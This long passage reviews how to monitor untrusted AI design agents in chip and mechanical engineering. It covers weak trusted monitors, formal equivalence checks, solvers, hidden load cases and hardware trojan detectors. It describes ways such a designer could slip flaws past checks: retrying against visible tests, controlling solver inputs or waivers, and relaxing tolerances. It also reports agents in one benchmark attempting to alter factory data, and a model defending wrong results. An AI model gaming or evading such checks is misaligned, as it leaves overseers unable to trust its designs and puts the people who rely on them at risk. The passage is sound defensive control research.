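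Training on the monitor's own task works better. Kou and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B on questions about drawings, first with worked answers and then with reinforcement learning. Its anomaly detection score rose from 63 to 87 per cent, higher than any of the general models scored, and its consistency judgment score rose from 49 to 79 per cent. However, the test questions came from the same process as the training questions, so the model had trained on similar kinds of flaws. Training helped much less when Valverde and colleagues tried it on the task of matching views of a part.

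Training can also weaken the reasons for trusting the monitor if a firm lets its untrusted model write the training examples. Both of these projects used AI models to write questions and answers.

### Giving the monitor reference material

A remedy that takes fewer resources is to leave the model unchanged and supply relevant documents with each design. In *SecureRAG-RTL*, Hasan, Airehenbuwa and colleagues (2026) tried this on 14 chip modules with known security flaws, using 50 entries from a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses. For each module, software compares a summary of the RTL with the entries and selects the ten closest matches. The model then checks the code for each of these weaknesses and quotes any faulty lines.

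Detection improved by about 30 percentage points on average over 18 models. The smallest models went from 14 to 40 per cent, the medium ones from 30 to 52 per cent, and the large commercial ones from 50 to 90 per cent. Since the models read the same code both times, the improvement suggests that a lack of knowledge explained much of their earlier failure. However, there were only 14 modules, so a single flaw changes a model's detection rate by about seven points. Hasan and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most, which is true in relative terms, but the large commercial models gained the most in the number of flaws found.

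The main weakness of this result for trusted monitoring is the lack of a false alarm rate. A list of ten possible weaknesses may lead a model to find one, and a model that objected to every module would score 100 per cent. Without results on sound modules, nobody can tell how useful the method would be at a 5 per cent audit rate. The data set contains a corrected version of each module, so the false alarm rate would be easy to measure.

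The matches also depend on which model writes the summaries. When the smallest models wrote them, the right weakness was among the ten matches for only three to seven of the 14 modules. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did, the right weakness was among the matches for all 14, so Hasan and colleagues use a model of that class to write the summaries. If a firm's only strong model is the untrusted one, people could check its summaries of a fixed catalogue once, but its summary of each new design would be additional untrusted output.

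In other domains, the reference material might be design standards, datasheets or past designs that failed. Dumont and colleagues' review system finds datasheets automatically and also collects any datasheet links in the schematic. If the designer is untrusted, it would be safer to take every datasheet from the manufacturer or the firm's own library. A catalogue of known weaknesses is still little help with a new one.

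### Smaller questions

A weak model that would struggle to judge whether a board is safe may still be able to check whether a pin accepts 3.3 V. Dumont and colleagues divide their reviews into narrow checks of this kind. One agent sorts the components on a page into groups, such as a voltage regulator with its resistors and capacitors. Several copies of a second agent then compare every pin in the group with the datasheets, and a third agent reconciles their verdicts. Reviewing a typical ten-page schematic takes less than 20 minutes, but the company gives no accuracy figures.

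Tests of four models by Li and colleagues provide indirect support. Adding four overlapping close-ups to the full drawing raised average accuracy from 36 to 49 per cent. When the models first had to locate the relevant region themselves and then re-examine it, the average rose only to 41 per cent, and accuracy on mechanical drawings fell from 44 to 36 per cent. This suggests that ordinary software should divide the drawings by fixed rules where possible.

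Questions about individual pins miss some flaws. If twelve devices each draw a permitted 100 mA from a regulator rated at 1 A, every pin passes but the regulator is overloaded. Someone has to add questions about totals and interactions, which requires engineering knowledge the monitor lacks.

False alarms also accumulate. If a model flags 1 per cent of correct pins, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one pin on 87 per cent of correct boards with 200 pins. The suspicion score therefore has to reflect the number and severity of the flags.

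### Asking the designer for a justification

The untrusted model presumably has a reason for each value it chose, and the monitor could prompt it for that reason. For example, suppose it designs a steel bracket with an arm 20 mm wide and 8 mm thick, which carries 500 N at 100 mm from the wall. It might justify these dimensions by stating that the bending stress is 234 MPa and the steel yields at 355 MPa. A monitor with little knowledge of brackets can check this justification much more easily than it can judge the design from scratch, because it can have trusted software repeat the stress calculation and can look up the yield strength.

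Direct evidence on this remedy is scarce, and a justification covers only what the designer chose to discuss. The calculation may be correct while 500 N is the wrong load, or the arm may fail from repeated loading that the designer didn't mention. The load cases should therefore come from human-written requirements, and a missing load case should raise the suspicion score.

A weak monitor may also accept a fluent explanation that it cannot assess. One precaution is to have the monitor give the design a suspicion score before it sees the designer's justification, and to let the justification lower that score only where trusted software has confirmed its claims. This makes false alarms harder to dismiss, but it prevents the designer from using unverified claims to lower a score that is correctly high.

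### Properties that a formal tool can prove

For digital circuits, the weak model can write properties and have a formal tool check them. A property is a precise statement about the circuit's behaviour, such as "if the load signal is on, the timer reads seven at the next tick". The tool tries to prove that the property holds for every possible input. A false property fails the proof, as a wrong translation does in *RTLREX*.

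In a small case study, *EquivSVA* (Aditi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 24 behaviours of simple circuits such as timers, counters and arbiters. Each behaviour had four correct versions with differently written RTL, making 96 circuits. The model produced 293 properties that the tools could process and that referred only to signals at the circuit's interface. The formal tool proved 93 of them (32 per cent), and 51 of the 96 circuits had no proven properties.

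A proven property can still fail to detect flaws. Aditi also made three altered circuits, called mutants, for each behaviour, and the proven properties detected 11 of the 72 mutants, or 15 per cent. The data set's own reference properties, about eight for each behaviour, detect every mutant. The formal method could therefore have found all of these flaws if the weak model had chosen better properties.

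The model was also sensitive to how the RTL was written. For 14 of the 24 behaviours, the number of proven properties differed between circuits that behave identically. Converting the RTL to a canonical form first might reduce this variation.

Using the method on an untrusted design would be harder. All 96 circuits were correct, so the 200 unproven properties mostly reflect the model's mistakes. If the circuit might be flawed, a failed proof could mean a bad property or a bad circuit, though at this error rate it would usually be the property. A model that writes properties from a flawed circuit may also describe the flaw as intended behaviour, so it should work from the specification instead. Aditi presents the experiment as a demonstration with one small model. A stronger trusted model would probably do better, but real chips are far more complicated than these circuits.

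### When trusted models improve too

These weaknesses may persist even as trusted models improve, because the designers improve at the same time. Li and colleagues' results give some evidence that trusted models are improving: GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model of its generation, beats the earlier GPT-5.5 by 14 points. But a deliberate flaw only has to involve something that the designer understands and the monitor doesn't, so the monitor's success depends on the gap between the two models in the domain of the design.

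That gap varies a great deal between domains. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol is the untrusted designer. On the drawings of Li and colleagues, four possible monitors trail it by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Monitor | Mechanical | Architectural | Transportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 31 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36 | 28 | 26 |

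Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly matches the designer on mechanical drawings but is far behind on the other two kinds. A firm that tested it only on machine parts would overestimate how well it could monitor a railway design. Kou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on drawings, and it beat every larger general model in their comparison. This makes a small monitor trained well on one narrow domain more promising than a general one.

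However, a small gap in average scores does not show that the monitor can answer the same questions as the designer. On architectural drawings, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna each answer slightly fewer than half of the questions correctly, but they may get different questions right. The firm would need to look at the questions that the designer gets right and the monitor gets wrong, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes either model.

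## Rule checks, formal tools and physics solvers as monitors

Engineers already check designs with software that contains much of the knowledge a weak trusted model lacks. The software has no motives, so they need not worry about it colluding with the untrusted model, and they can use it as a monitor that flags every design that fails its checks. However, each program checks only one narrow aspect of a design, and someone has to supply its inputs.

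### Rule checks on schematics and layouts

An electrical rule check takes a schematic or netlist in which each pin has a type, such as input, output or power, and looks for connection errors, such as two outputs on the same wire or an unconnected input. A pass proves that the connections follow the rules, but a design can still pass with a resistor that has ten times the right value.

A design-rule check measures every shape in the layout against a file of geometric rules from the factory, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. If the layout passes, the factory can expect to make the shapes reliably, but they may still form the wrong circuit.

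Layout-versus-schematic software recognises the components and wires in a layout, builds a netlist from them and compares it with the schematic's netlist. A pass proves that the layout contains the circuit in the schematic. If the schematic connects an amplifier to the wrong point, a layout with the same mistake passes.

*Academia x Industry* (2026) recommends these checks, together with timing analysis, as ready-made graders for AI design agents, because they give a repeatable pass or fail without human labels. It calls their results ground truth, which is fair for compliance with the rules, but a chip that complies with every rule may still not work.

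Rule checks can miss most bad circuits. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), 15 combinations of model and software made 2,250 attempts at 50 analog circuits. Of the 1,388 failed attempts, only 24 broke the rules on permitted components and interfaces. The others failed the electrical tests, so the rules alone would have caught less than 2 per cent of the bad circuits. The agents could correct rule violations before submitting, so the rules may also have prevented some failures.

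### A combined circuit that exposes any disagreement

Simulation tests a digital circuit on selected inputs and can miss a fault that only a rare input triggers. Testing every input is rarely possible. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. Equivalence checking, the kind of proof used in *RTLREX*, covers every input, but *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee et al., 2026) notes that it needs a trusted reference design and more computation than simulating selected inputs.

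The tool instead joins the two circuits into one, which engineers call a miter. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, describe the standard construction. Both circuits receive the same inputs. An XOR gate compares each pair of corresponding outputs and produces 1 if they differ. An OR gate then combines the results into a single output:

z = (y₁ ⊕ y₁′) ∨ (y₂ ⊕ y₂′) ∨ … ∨ (yₘ ⊕ yₘ′)

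The two circuits are equivalent if no input can make z equal 1. For example, suppose the reference outputs 1 only when inputs a and b are both 1, while the new circuit outputs 1 when at least one of them is. Tests with both inputs at 0 or both at 1 would find no difference. But with a = 1 and b = 0, the outputs differ and z becomes 1.

To search for such an input, the tool translates every gate into logical conditions. A gate with c = a AND b gives three conditions: c requires a, c requires b, and a and b together require c. The tool adds the condition z = 1 and passes all the conditions to a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy them all, those values include an input on which the circuits disagree. If it derives a contradiction, the circuits are equivalent, and the derivation is a certificate that a simpler program can check step by step.

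A certificate shows that a design is correct only if the formula it refers to describes that design. Shen and colleagues consider a vendor who wants to prove that a secret circuit is correct. If the vendor also controls the hidden formula, the proof may concern a different circuit, so their method has to ensure that the formula matches the secret circuit. A firm that has the design file can generate the formula itself and then accept a certificate even from an untrusted source.

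For circuits with memory, *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) requires z to stay at 0 for every possible sequence of inputs, starting from a specified initial state. The tool also has to match corresponding outputs. *EquivFusion* (2026) pairs them by name and stops with an error if their number, names or types differ. According to *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026), proofs become harder when synthesis has heavily restructured the circuit.

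The reference is often the hardest input to obtain. A trusted model could write it from the specification. In *VeriThoughts*, Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues (2025) did something similar. They had one model describe existing Verilog modules and another write new modules from the descriptions, then compared old and new with an equivalence checker. Of the 50 mismatches they examined by hand, the description alone was wrong in 33, the new code alone in eight, and both in nine. A firm should therefore expect many false alarms from vague or mistaken specifications. They found no errors in the 50 matches they examined, but a sample of that size is still compatible with an error rate of about 6 per cent.

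### Checking whether the parts fit

An interference check calculates the volume that any two parts in a CAD assembly share. If the result is zero, the parts fit at their exact design dimensions in the position tested, but a hinge may still collide with its frame when it opens. Deliberate overlaps, such as a shaft pressed into a slightly smaller hole, need the same kind of record as the pipe in the wall.

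Real parts differ slightly from their design dimensions. Tolerance stack-up analysis calculates how these differences combine. Suppose a bearing, a gear and a spacer sit side by side in a slot in a housing:

| Part | Width | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Slot in the housing | 60.25 mm | ±0.10 mm |
| Bearing | 15.00 mm | ±0.10 mm |
| Gear | 25.00 mm | ±0.10 mm |
| Spacer | 20.00 mm | ±0.10 mm |

The three inner parts add up to 60.00 mm, which leaves a gap of 0.25 mm, so the assembly passes the interference check. A worst-case analysis adds the four tolerances to get ±0.40 mm, so the gap can be anything from −0.15 to 0.65 mm. A negative gap means the parts don't fit, so the design fails.

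The root-sum-square method assumes that the dimensions vary independently, which makes it unlikely that all four are at their worst together. It squares the tolerances, adds them and takes the square root:

√(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.20 mm

The gap now ranges from 0.05 to 0.45 mm, and the same design passes. If each tolerance equals three standard deviations of a normal distribution centred on the design dimension, about one assembly in 11,000 will not fit.

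That estimate depends heavily on the factory. If its machines shift every average dimension by 0.05 mm in the unfavourable direction and the scatter stays the same, the average gap falls to 0.05 mm and about 23 per cent of assemblies don't fit. The people responsible for production should therefore supply the method and the figures for scatter, preferably based on measurements of earlier parts.

### Finite-element analysis

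Finite-element analysis estimates how a part responds to forces, heat or other physical conditions. The software divides the part into a mesh of small elements. For a simple strength analysis, it combines the stiffness of all the elements into one set of equations, Ku = f, where K is the stiffness, f the loads and u the unknown displacements. It then solves for u and uses u to calculate the stresses.

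The user then compares the highest stress with a limit. For the steel bracket discussed earlier, the stress is 234 MPa and the steel yields at 355 MPa, giving a safety factor of about 1.5. A pass means that the modelled part stays within its limit under the modelled loads. Fatigue, buckling and vibration need separate analyses. The boundary conditions, which describe how the part is held, can change the result. A model with perfectly rigid supports will usually understate how far the real part bends.

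Simulation software can run without errors on the wrong problem. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write input files for 220 simulations. When the models could use only error messages to correct their files, 39 to 40 per cent of all simulations ran but fell short of the study's threshold for matching the requested physics. That was about half of those that ran. Typical mistakes included a wrong boundary condition or material property, and the resulting pictures looked plausible.

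Song and colleagues also built software to check the setup. It reads the input file, works out which equations the file represents and compares them with a list of the intended ones. With this feedback, the share of simulations that ran on the wrong physics fell to between 28 and 31 per cent. The AI model had extracted the list from the request, so users of an untrusted model should write or approve the list themselves. The comparison does not cover mesh quality or every material value.

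Asking the model to explain a suspicious result may not help. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes AI-assisted simulations in which the model defended a wrong result with plausible physical arguments and, when prompted further, offered more justification instead of correcting it. Rerunning the analysis from trusted inputs is safer.

### Who supplies the inputs

A pass from any of these programs is relative to the rules, load cases, material data, mesh, boundary conditions and waivers that somebody supplied. A waiver is permission to ignore a particular violation. If the untrusted model supplies one of these inputs, the result is only as trustworthy as the model is on that point. The design itself has to come from the untrusted model, but the following inputs should come from elsewhere:

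| Check | Inputs the untrusted model should not control |
|---|---|
| Electrical rules | Pin types, rules and waivers |
| Design rules | The factory's rule file and waivers |
| Layout versus schematic | An approved schematic and the rules for recognising components |
| Equivalence | The reference circuit, output pairs, initial state and any excluded inputs |
| Interference | Positions to test, range of motion and permitted overlaps |
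| Tolerance stack-up | The required gap, method of calculation and production data |
| Finite-element analysis | Load cases, material data, supports, mesh requirements and limits |

The factory can supply its own rules and the supplier can provide the material data, but users also have to check that the analysis and the purchase order specify the same material. Otherwise the firm may buy a weaker alloy than the one it analysed.

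The untrusted model may still propose inputs, since writing them all by hand would take a lot of expert time, but a person has to approve each proposal that affects the result. The record of a waiver should identify the exact violation and the reason for accepting it. The waiver should lapse if that part of the design changes.

Users also need to run the final check on a computer that the untrusted model cannot change. During the development of *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, reviewers found attempts to alter the factory data used in simulation. The benchmark now transfers only the finished circuit to a separate environment that protects the tests and factory data.

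### Two designers with solvers in the loop

Engineering software is also useful to the designer, and two systems from 2026 give an AI agent repeated access to it.

*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama et al., 2026) describes a system that designs load-bearing parts. Mechanical engineers helped write 20 load cases, each with fixed supports, forces and an allowed space. Each case has versions at five sizes and five force levels, which makes 500 variants. One agent plans the part, another writes the CAD code, and two more review the shape and the strength. The agents may revise a design up to ten times, and they can read the solver's results but not change them.

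The agents' goal was a safety factor between 2 and 5 with as little material as possible. Across four models, 49 of 83 designs (59 per cent) reached that range when the agents received finite-element results, compared with 6 of 27 (22 per cent) when they did not.

Most of this improvement came from avoiding waste. Without solver feedback, 50 to 80 per cent of each model's designs were too strong, compared with 18 to 33 per cent with feedback. The share of designs that were too weak changed less consistently, falling from 29 to 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 but staying at 25 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These percentages come from very small groups, so they are weak evidence of how often the system would produce an unsafe part.

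The most common failures were parts that extended beyond the allowed space and pieces that didn't connect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the allowed space in 86 per cent of its designs and Gemini 3 Flash in 9 per cent. A strength analysis alone would not catch parts that exceed the allowed space, because they can still be strong enough.

Yu and colleagues used a longer process to design a wind turbine foundation. Their system first removes material that carries little load from a rough shape. It then scales the shape up, adjusts the dimensions of its members and simulates the whole turbine in wind and waves. The process ends only when the solvers detect no violation of the strength, stability or fatigue limits and an internal reviewer scores the design at least 85 out of 100.

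That reviewer is a formula in which steel use and cost make up 55 per cent of the score, and capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life make up 15 per cent each. It calculates the score from figures the system has already produced, without running a solver. For a reference fleet of 11 existing projects, its scores agreed reasonably well with scores based on published rules, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

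Yu and colleagues call the resulting design "certifiable", but "approvable as a concept, after expert review" would be more exact. The evidence is the concept-level approval described earlier, for a design that scored 91. Experts at the China Classification Society asked first about the general design and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions.

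The single approval is also little evidence of how well the internal reviewer works as a monitor. Yu and colleagues regard it as validation of the 85-point threshold, but they submitted only their highest-scoring design. Nobody knows whether the society would have rejected designs that scored 80, or how many that scored 86 it would have accepted. Estimating the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate would require those results.

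The system can also change how its own checks run. If a solver fails to find a solution, the agent may relax the solver's tolerance and accept a less exact answer. This is normal engineering practice, but under the assumptions of AI control it gives the designer some influence over the result. Yu and colleagues recommend fixed tool settings for designs that go to a regulator, and their system records every solver input. An independent rerun with the original settings would make those records more useful.

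### Checks the designer has not seen

A check gives weaker evidence if the untrusted model can run it repeatedly while designing than if it runs only on the final design. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of flawed designs. If the model has a single attempt, a flawed design has a 10 per cent chance of getting through. If the model can try 20 different flawed designs and submit any that passes, the chance that at least one gets through is 88 per cent, assuming the misses are independent.

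The same thing can happen without intent to deceive. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns that an agent that sees every test result may adapt its design to those tests without meeting the underlying requirement. Withholding the final tests reduces this risk.

Tests that the designer writes for itself can also miss its errors or repeat them. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 incorrect finite-element programs that AI agents had submitted as finished. In 73 per cent of cases, the agent's tests covered too little. In 28.5 per cent, the tests contained the same error as the program and so did not reveal it. AI models classified the cases, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249.

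Hamdi and colleagues then separated programming from testing, using a tester that could run the program but not read its source code. This arrangement had an estimated 89 per cent chance of producing a correct program three times in a row, compared with at most 79 per cent for agents that tested their own work. Some of the difference may come from the models, because the experiment with separate roles used two that the other agentic experiments did not include. If the designer is untrusted, the tester would also have to be a trusted model or a person.

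Users can provide one set of checks for design work and keep another for acceptance. This is better than taking the solver away from the designer, given how much it helped in *Physics-in-the-Loop*. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* uses separate checks in this way. Its agents know every electrical requirement and can simulate as often as they like, but they never see how the final tests implement the requirements. The strongest configuration still met the full specification in 78 per cent of its attempts, and the weakest in 8 per cent.

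In mechanical design, users can withhold load cases from the designer. If the steel bracket stands on edge, its arm is 8 mm wide and 20 mm tall. Under the same downward load of 500 N, the bending stress is only 94 MPa and the safety factor is 3.8. If the load turns 30 degrees to the side, the stress at one corner rises to 198 MPa and the safety factor falls to 1.8. A designer that knew only about the downward load could have made the arm even thinner.

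This sensitivity is a known side effect of optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) notes that small departures from the assumed conditions can severely degrade an optimised design. *On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads* (Kočvara, 2013) quotes an engineer whose company always rotates the stated loads by up to 30 degrees for this reason.

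Kočvara measures how much worse a design performs under loads close to the stated ones. A structure's compliance, fᵀK⁻¹f, measures how much it gives way under a load f. The method searches for the nearby load that gives the highest compliance, then divides that compliance by the highest compliance under the stated loads. Kočvara calls this ratio the design's vulnerability and accepts a value of up to 1.05 as almost robust. In one example, the best structure for a horizontal load is a single horizontal bar, which has almost no resistance to a vertical push, so its vulnerability approaches infinity. Adding the most dangerous load to the requirements produced a new design with a vulnerability of 2.25, and adding one more load produced a robust design.

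This search is useful for AI control because users can run it after the design arrives. Trusted software derives the exact load case from the finished design, so the untrusted model cannot know it in advance. But the search covers only loads at the same points as the stated ones, so it would not show what happens when somebody stands on a part meant to carry a cable.

Hidden load cases should still follow from requirements the designer knows. If the specification says the load may turn by up to 30 degrees, the users can keep the tested angles secret. Testing with an unannounced load of twice the stated size would fail sound designs and push the designer towards wasteful ones. Each hidden case loses value when the designer learns the result, so users should reveal as little as possible after a failure and replace the cases over time.

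### Solver error, physical tests and tool qualification

Even with correct inputs, a calculation can be wrong, for instance because a coarse mesh misses the highest stress. Suppose an analysis gives 150 MPa with 4 mm elements, 170 MPa with 2 mm elements and 178 MPa with 1 mm elements. The first increase is 2.5 times the second. If that pattern continues, the stress will settle at about 183 MPa. With a limit of 180 MPa, the part passes on the finest mesh but probably shouldn't. Users should therefore require results from at least three meshes.

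Some errors do not disappear with a finer mesh. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the calculated stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer, so the user has to model the small radius of the real part. Standard elements can also cause errors by making rubber-like materials, which hardly change in volume, appear much too stiff. The tool in *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) warns about these materials but then uses standard elements anyway. A firm should treat such warnings as failures until an engineer has reviewed them.

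Problems with known answers help reveal mistakes in the software and in how an agent uses it. In *MarkovSim* (2026), an AI agent attempted six standard problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10 per cent of the reference. One run produced no result, and another was off by minus 198 per cent, which corresponds to a value of about the right size with the wrong sign. The agent had solved that same problem correctly in the two earlier runs, so a single successful trial would not have shown that it was reliable.

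Matching a known answer shows that the software solves its equations correctly, but only a physical test can show that those equations describe the real part. For the original bracket, a calculated stress of 234 MPa corresponds to a strain of about 1,110 millionths. If a gauge on a prototype measures 1,250 millionths under the same load, the real strain is about 12 per cent higher than predicted, and engineers have to find the cause or allow for the difference in the limit.

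A successful test supports the model only for similar shapes, materials and loads. A bracket that bends as predicted under one steady load does not confirm a prediction of its fatigue life. Users should choose the measurement points and take the readings themselves. Building a prototype of every design is too expensive, so most designs will depend on models that the firm has validated on earlier designs.

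Standards for safety-critical products require developers to consider errors in their tools. DO-254, the guidance that aviation authorities accept for airborne electronic hardware, distinguishes design tools, which can introduce an error, from verification tools, which can fail to detect one. A developer need not qualify a tool if somebody independently assesses its output. Otherwise, the guidance calls for qualifying design tools at the three most critical of its five levels and verification tools at the top two. Evidence for qualification can include relevant experience with the tool and tests showing that it works correctly for its intended use.

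Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the developer assigns a tool one of three confidence levels. The level depends on whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected, and on how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect the malfunction. The least demanding level requires no qualification. At the other two, the developer can cite evidence from past use, assess how the tool was developed, validate the tool directly or use one developed to a safety standard. For the most critical functions, the standard recommends the last two methods over the others.

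Both documents mainly address accidental malfunctions. A qualified solver will still give a misleading result if it receives the wrong load case. An AI designer could count as a tool under these rules, but a good record would be weak evidence that it is trustworthy, since it might sabotage only a few designs. DO-254 accepts independent assessment in place of qualification, which suits an untrusted designer better because it covers each design.

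## Hardware description code as a test case

Engineers developed most of these checks to catch honest mistakes. There is less evidence about catching deliberate flaws, and much of the best evidence comes from chip design, where security researchers put harmful changes into circuits and count how many a detector finds. Their results give a rough idea of how well a monitor could work on physical designs and how easily a test can overstate its performance.

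### Why RTL is the best available stand-in

Before a chip is manufactured, engineers can treat its RTL much like software. A language model can read it, a simulator can run it, and an equivalence checker can compare two versions. After manufacture, a mistake in the RTL is as permanent as one in a casting, and Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) note in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* that the remedy is a costly recall. AI agents already write RTL, including the code for the processor in *Design Conductor*.

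Research on deliberate flaws in chips, known as hardware trojans, is much older than AI design agents, with surveys published in 2010. A hardware trojan has a condition that is rarely true and a harmful effect that occurs when the condition is met, such as a wrong output or a leaked key. Ordinary tests will probably never meet the condition. Researchers usually attribute trojans to outside suppliers or dishonest employees, but a firm that uses an untrusted model faces a similar risk.

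Much of this research uses Trust-Hub, a public collection of 106 circuits that contain trojans. Many reuse the same few host circuits with different trojans. The examples are artificial because researchers have no real ones to study. Krieg's *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* states that, as of 2023, nobody had reported an actual attack with a hardware trojan.

### Finding a trojan in readable code

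In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a much larger data set. They took about 4,000 sound Verilog designs and asked GPT-4.1 for four flawed versions of each, one for each kind of harm: changed behaviour, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. This produced over 17,000 flawed designs with a label on every line. A script then removed comments and names that gave the trojans away.

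The detector uses a language model with extra training on RTL to convert each design into a list of numbers. A conventional classifier learns from these lists which designs are flawed, and another does the same for individual lines.

The usual score in this field is F1, which combines the catch rate with the precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

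The detector reaches an F1 of 0.99 for whole designs. For individual lines, it reaches a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.93, the average of its F1 for flawed lines (0.88 to 0.89) and sound lines (0.96). Context matters, because the F1 for flawed lines was only about 0.81 when the classifier received each line without its neighbours. Xiao, Wang and colleagues also report that the flawed lines consistently rank among the most suspicious 3 to 5 per cent. An expert could therefore skip most of a design, though the average design in the data set has only about 110 lines and could be read in full.

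The score of 0.99 should also be compared with what a detector would score by flagging every design. Because about 80 per cent of the test designs are flawed, that detector would have a precision of 80 per cent, a catch rate of 100 per cent and an F1 of 0.89. One of the older detectors in the comparison, which analyses netlists, scored 0.88.

For a firm whose designs are nearly all sound, the false alarm rate matters more than F1. The published figures imply that *TrojanLoC* catches 99 per cent of the flawed designs with a false alarm rate of about 4 per cent. If it kept those rates on the 1,000 designs discussed earlier, ten of which are flawed, it would flag nearly all ten along with about 40 sound designs, which just fits the budget of 50 audits. It would be an excellent monitor, even though its F1 would fall to about 0.33 because four out of five flags would be false.

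GPT-4o did nearly as well with no special training. When Xiao, Wang and colleagues asked it whether each design contained a trojan, it caught 94 per cent at about the same false alarm rate. This is encouraging for trusted monitoring, since GPT-4o is now an old model. However, the trojans may have been easy to spot, because GPT-4.1 had instructions to insert a specific kind with a clear malicious pattern and had no reviewer to get past.

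An earlier and much smaller test shows that a perfect catch rate can mean little without a false alarm rate. In *TrojanWhisper*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) gave three general models 14 trojan-infected versions of three small circuits and a list of suspicious patterns. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found all 14 trojans. To check that the models weren't just remembering published code, the researchers rewrote each circuit without changing its function. Gemini 1.5 Pro still found all 14, and GPT-4o found 12. But the test included no trojan-free circuits, so, like the results of *SecureRAG-RTL*, it gives no false alarm rate.

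The models were less reliable at locating the harmful effect. Only 32 per cent of the lines that GPT-4o identified as part of it were correct, and this fell to 20 per cent after the rewriting. An expert who began an audit with those lines would often start in the wrong place. But GPT-4o took about six seconds and cost less than one cent per circuit, so a firm could afford to run it on every design.

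*Hybrid Structural and Semantic Analysis for RTL-Level Hardware Trojan Detection* (Dey, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model less to work out. Ordinary software analyses the structure of the RTL and writes a plain-text summary. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, reads the summary and gives a suspicion score, which the software combines with its own measurements of unusual structure. The method needs no training and runs on a firm's own computers, which helps when designs are confidential.

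The same model mostly wrote unprovable properties in *EquivSVA*, so the structural measurements may contribute more than the model's judgement. Dey and colleagues also tested the method only on Trust-Hub's versions of one encryption circuit, AES, and those examples have their own problems.

### Finding it among the gates

Without RTL that it can trust, a firm has to look for the trojan among the thousands of gates in the netlist.

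In 2025, a contest organised by the design-software company Cadence set this task for ten known types of trojan. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) solved it with hand-written rules in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*. They studied the published RTL of each type and worked out the pattern of gates it leaves after synthesis. Their program searches the netlist for these patterns and lists the gates that belong to the trojan.

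On the contest's 60 hidden netlists, the program recognised all 40 that contained a trojan and 19 of the 20 that did not. It identified the trojan's gates with an average F1 of 0.957 and processed all 60 netlists in under a minute. The top five contest teams averaged an F1 of 0.886 and judged only 70 per cent of the clean netlists correctly. The program's one false alarm in 20 clean netlists is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of anything from nearly zero to about 25 per cent. Every contest team made the same mistake on that netlist, so running several detectors would not have helped.

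Nader Tehrani and colleagues also trained a small language model on the contest's 30 public netlists. It found 83 per cent of the trojan gates, but four out of five of its flags were wrong, giving an F1 score of 0.254. When a firm has only a few examples of a known kind of flaw, expert rules may therefore work better than a trained detector. However, the rules cover only the ten types in the contest, and the test included no others.

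Whitten and colleagues trained a detector that does not depend on a list of types. It uses five measurements for each gate, such as the distance to the nearest input. In a test on 11,392 gates from 30 Trust-Hub circuits, it found about 50 of 72 trojan gates and raised 54 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.568. The false alarm rate is under half a per cent, but it would still produce over 4,700 false alarms in a block of a million gates.

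An expert examining those gates needs to know why the detector flagged them. Whitten and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP, two common methods of explaining a detector's decisions, on the same detector. The two methods agreed only moderately on which measurements mattered (correlation 0.30). Explanations that describe the circuit or show similar gates from past cases would give the expert something to check.

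### When the test resembles the training data

Most of these detectors learn from examples, and the choice of test examples can change the score more than the choice of detector. This is a serious problem with Trust-Hub because it reuses host circuits. If one version of a circuit is in the training data and another is in the test data, the detector has trained on almost everything in the test circuit except the trojan.

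Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured the effect on 16 netlists from five families of host circuit. They kept the detectors and their settings the same and changed only how they separated the test gates from the training gates. The results for two standard classifiers, random forest and XGBoost, were as follows:

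| Source of the test gates | Random forest: catch rate | Random forest: F1 | XGBoost: catch rate | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any netlist, at random | 85% | 0.91 | 94% | 0.95 |
| A netlist absent from the training data | 57% | 0.64 | 73% | 0.73 |
| A host family absent from the training data | 39% | 0.46 | 55% | 0.46 |

In the four families with more than one version, all but two of the 46,628 sound gates share a name with a gate in another version. A random split therefore mainly measures how well the detector handles familiar circuits.

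Five families are too few to support a general estimate of the drop's size, and results varied widely between them. With the whole family withheld, the classifiers caught at least 92 per cent of the trojan gates in one family but no more than 20 per cent in another. Still, both classifiers did worse on average in every comparison, and the drop persisted when Xiao, Xu and colleagues changed the measurements and random seeds.

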